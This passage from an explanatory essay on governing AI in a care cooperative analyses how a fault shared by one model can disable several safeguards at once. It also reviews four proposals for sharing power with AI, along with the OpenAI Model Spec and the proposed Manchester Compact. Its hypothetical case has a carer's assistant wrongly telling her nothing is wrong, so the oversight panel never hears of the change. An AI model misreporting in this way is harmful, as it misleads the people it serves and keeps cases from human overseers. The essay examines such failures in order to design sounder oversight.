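Now add a 10% chance of a fault that disables all three, such as an error in an AI model they all use. In the other 90% of cases they fail independently, as before:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072, or about 10.7%

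The risk is now about thirteen times as high, although each safeguard looks almost as reliable as before when tested alone. The same method shows which remedies help:

| Arrangement, with a 10% chance of a shared fault | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three safeguards, all exposed to the fault | 10.7% |
| Five safeguards, all exposed | 10.0% |
| Three safeguards, one of them not exposed | 2.7% |
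| The same, but the unexposed one fails 40% of the time | 5.4% |

Two extra safeguards on the same model barely help, because the risk cannot fall below the 10% chance of the shared fault. Replacing one of the three with a safeguard outside the model cuts the risk by about three quarters. Even a replacement that fails twice as often cuts it by half. A slow or forgetful human check can therefore be more valuable than a third excellent AI check, if its failures have different causes.

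### What the cooperative's safeguards share

Similar errors make 300 assistants worth far fewer independent ones when they vote. Shared faults can also connect safeguards that look quite different:

| Safeguard | What it shares with the coordinator | What survives a fault in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast by assistants | Model, supplier and data | Only votes that members cast themselves |
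| Objections that send a proposal back to the board | The assistants that draw attention to proposals | Objections from members who read proposals unaided |
| The panel | Records of past schedules | The panel's own judgment, once somebody complains |
| Joint refusal | Its trigger, which is an ignored panel ruling | The refusal, if the panel has ruled |
| Leaving for another cooperative | Exported records, and perhaps the supplier | A move to a cooperative with a different model |
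| A week planned by hand | Client records | The planning |

Suppose the model treats every change without an end date as temporary. The coordinator moves Ines's client and records the change as temporary cover. Her assistant also treats the change as temporary and tells her that nothing is wrong, so she doesn't complain. The panel never hears the case, and without its ruling the agreement to refuse together never takes effect. The panel's members may be entirely independent of the supplier, but they depend on its software to bring them cases.

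The cooperative needs a warning that comes from outside the system, and its clients could provide one. When a stranger comes to the door, a client can tell without any software that his carer has changed. Every client could have a sheet of paper with the regular carer's name and a phone number for the panel. Some clients would lose the sheet or be too ill to call, but the calculation above suggests that even an unreliable check is worth having if it is independent.

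The members could also get their assistants from a second supplier. They should ask which model it uses, because two companies may sell products built on the same one. Different models can still make the same mistake if they take wrong driving times from the same records, so the panel should occasionally compare those records with the carers' own notes.

### Four proposals for sharing power with AI

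*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the broadest proposal, a federal scheme for society as a whole. It treats some AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside people, the state and companies. Local communities could refuse an AI system after studying its likely effects. AI's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it, and people could override its decisions where the stakes are high. Central bodies would investigate AI systems, impose duties on those who deploy them, and keep AI out of decisions about matters such as criminal sentences and asylum claims.

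The proposal's greatest strength is coverage, since it combines local refusal with central enforcement. Expiry dates would also help against slow centralization by making the centre justify keeping a power. But renewal can become routine. The United States has renewed the national emergency it declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than 45 years. The proposed veto also belongs to communities, so Ines could not use it alone. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply while decisions stall.

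The Foundation for American Innovation's *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* (2024) argues that no single system can serve everyone's interests, so people should have assistants that faithfully serve them and negotiate with other people's assistants. Ines's assistant could then object on her behalf. Lawyers already owe their clients this kind of loyalty, and the law could require it of companies that provide assistants.

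Loyalty would not have been enough in Ines's case, however. Her assistant knew that she wanted shorter days and voted accordingly, so it could have been loyal and still have misunderstood her. Loyal assistants can also serve people unequally well. In Anthropic's market experiment, each agent worked for one person, but people represented by the stronger model got better prices. That experiment tested delegation, and the agents had no legal duty of loyalty.

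In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes AI stewards that each look after one community or place. 6pack.care is a set of six design principles based on the ethics of care. Tang calls the stewards Kami, after the local spirits of Shinto. A river's Kami would not seek to run the forest. Engineers would have to build in this restraint through caps on resources, expiry dates and agreements not to expand, and any wider role would need new democratic approval. Otherwise Tang expects "imperial creep", the gradual growth of a steward beyond its original task.

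Using many small stewards could keep a fault from spreading as it would through one large system, and since people belong to several communities, no steward would control a person's whole life. But if the stewards all ran on one company's model, they would share its faults. Someone would also have to enforce the caps. Even a steward that served its community faithfully could carry out a majority's decision against Ines.

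Tang's practical evidence comes from public deliberation. In Taiwan's consultation on fraudulent online advertisements, the government sent 200,000 text messages, and a representative group of 447 citizens met in 44 online groups. AI transcribed the discussions and combined their proposals. The final package won more than 85% support across party lines, and amendments to the law passed within months. Tang helped develop these methods and so isn't a neutral judge of them. The results support using AI to aid discussion, but they do not show whether a steward with real powers would stay within its limits.

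The proposal closest to the cooperative's needs is by Nathan Schneider, who studies how online communities govern themselves. On most platforms, whoever runs the server has the final say. At Social.coop, a member-run social network to which Schneider belongs, technical volunteers sometimes carry out the members' decisions slowly or not at all. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* suggests that each community write a constitution in ordinary language and give an AI agent the technical powers to carry it out. The constitution could include vetoes or let a large majority overrule the agent.

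Members without technical skills could then write rules that take effect, and the cooperative's board would not have to wait for an engineer to restore Ines's schedule. The main weakness is that an AI agent can respond differently to the same text, and its training may bias how it reads the constitution. The model's developer therefore keeps some influence over every community that uses it. Ordinary software should count the votes, and people should settle disputes about meaning. Schneider, who had long favoured software that follows fixed rules, came to this view reluctantly and considers the strategy promising, but reports no trial of it.

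| Proposal | Who controls the AI | What one person can block | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Digital Gorilla* | Companies and agencies, under public oversight | Little alone; a community can refuse a system | Federal institutions, which inspired the scheme |
| User-loyal assistants | The user, within the provider's limits | What their own assistant agrees to | AI delegates without a duty of loyalty |
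| 6pack.care | A local community | Little alone, though they can appeal | AI-supported public deliberation |
| Constitutional agents | A community, with influence from the model's developer | Whatever the constitution reserves to them | Bots with administrative powers |

The cooperative could combine parts of all four. The coordinator's powers could expire each year, a constitution could list the protected pairings, and each carer could have a loyal assistant. But if one model ran everything, a single fault could still defeat all of these safeguards at once. Tang's case for diversity addresses this danger most directly, as do the competing public and private AI systems in *The Digital Gorilla*.

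### What companies and governments have promised

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made human agency one of five core values in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that followed this well would have told Ines that the rule could lose her a client.

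The change may be modest in practice. The Chinese news site iFeng reports OpenAI's statement that current models do not yet fully reflect the new document (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). Mowshowitz finds the new document similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

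Ines could not enforce the Model Spec herself. OpenAI writes it and trains the models, developers direct their products within OpenAI's limits, and users can direct the model only within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. If the cooperative's supplier used an OpenAI model, Ines would have the least authority of the three. The Model Spec states an aim but gives her no hearing or remedy if a model falls short. A consumer regulator might act against a company whose public statements were misleading, but that would be the regulator's decision.

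Governments have promised even less to individuals so far. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to accept that people must always keep control of AI. The proposal covers human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and disclosure of risks and incidents. The agreement would probably help people like Ines indirectly, because independent checks could reveal a fault that her cooperative would never find.

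The compact is only a proposal, so nobody can enforce it yet. Even if governments sign it, individuals could usually rely on it in court only after a country had written its terms into national law. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill. For now, Article 22 of the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive are more useful to a person facing a harmful automated decision, because they give some people a right to demand an answer.

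The cooperative could act now by copying the promise to support human agency into its contract with the supplier and defining what counts as a breach, such as failing to warn a carer before a vote that affects a protected client. Because carers such as Ines did not sign the contract, it should also say that any carer can enforce this term. English law has allowed contracts to give people who did not sign them this right since 1999.
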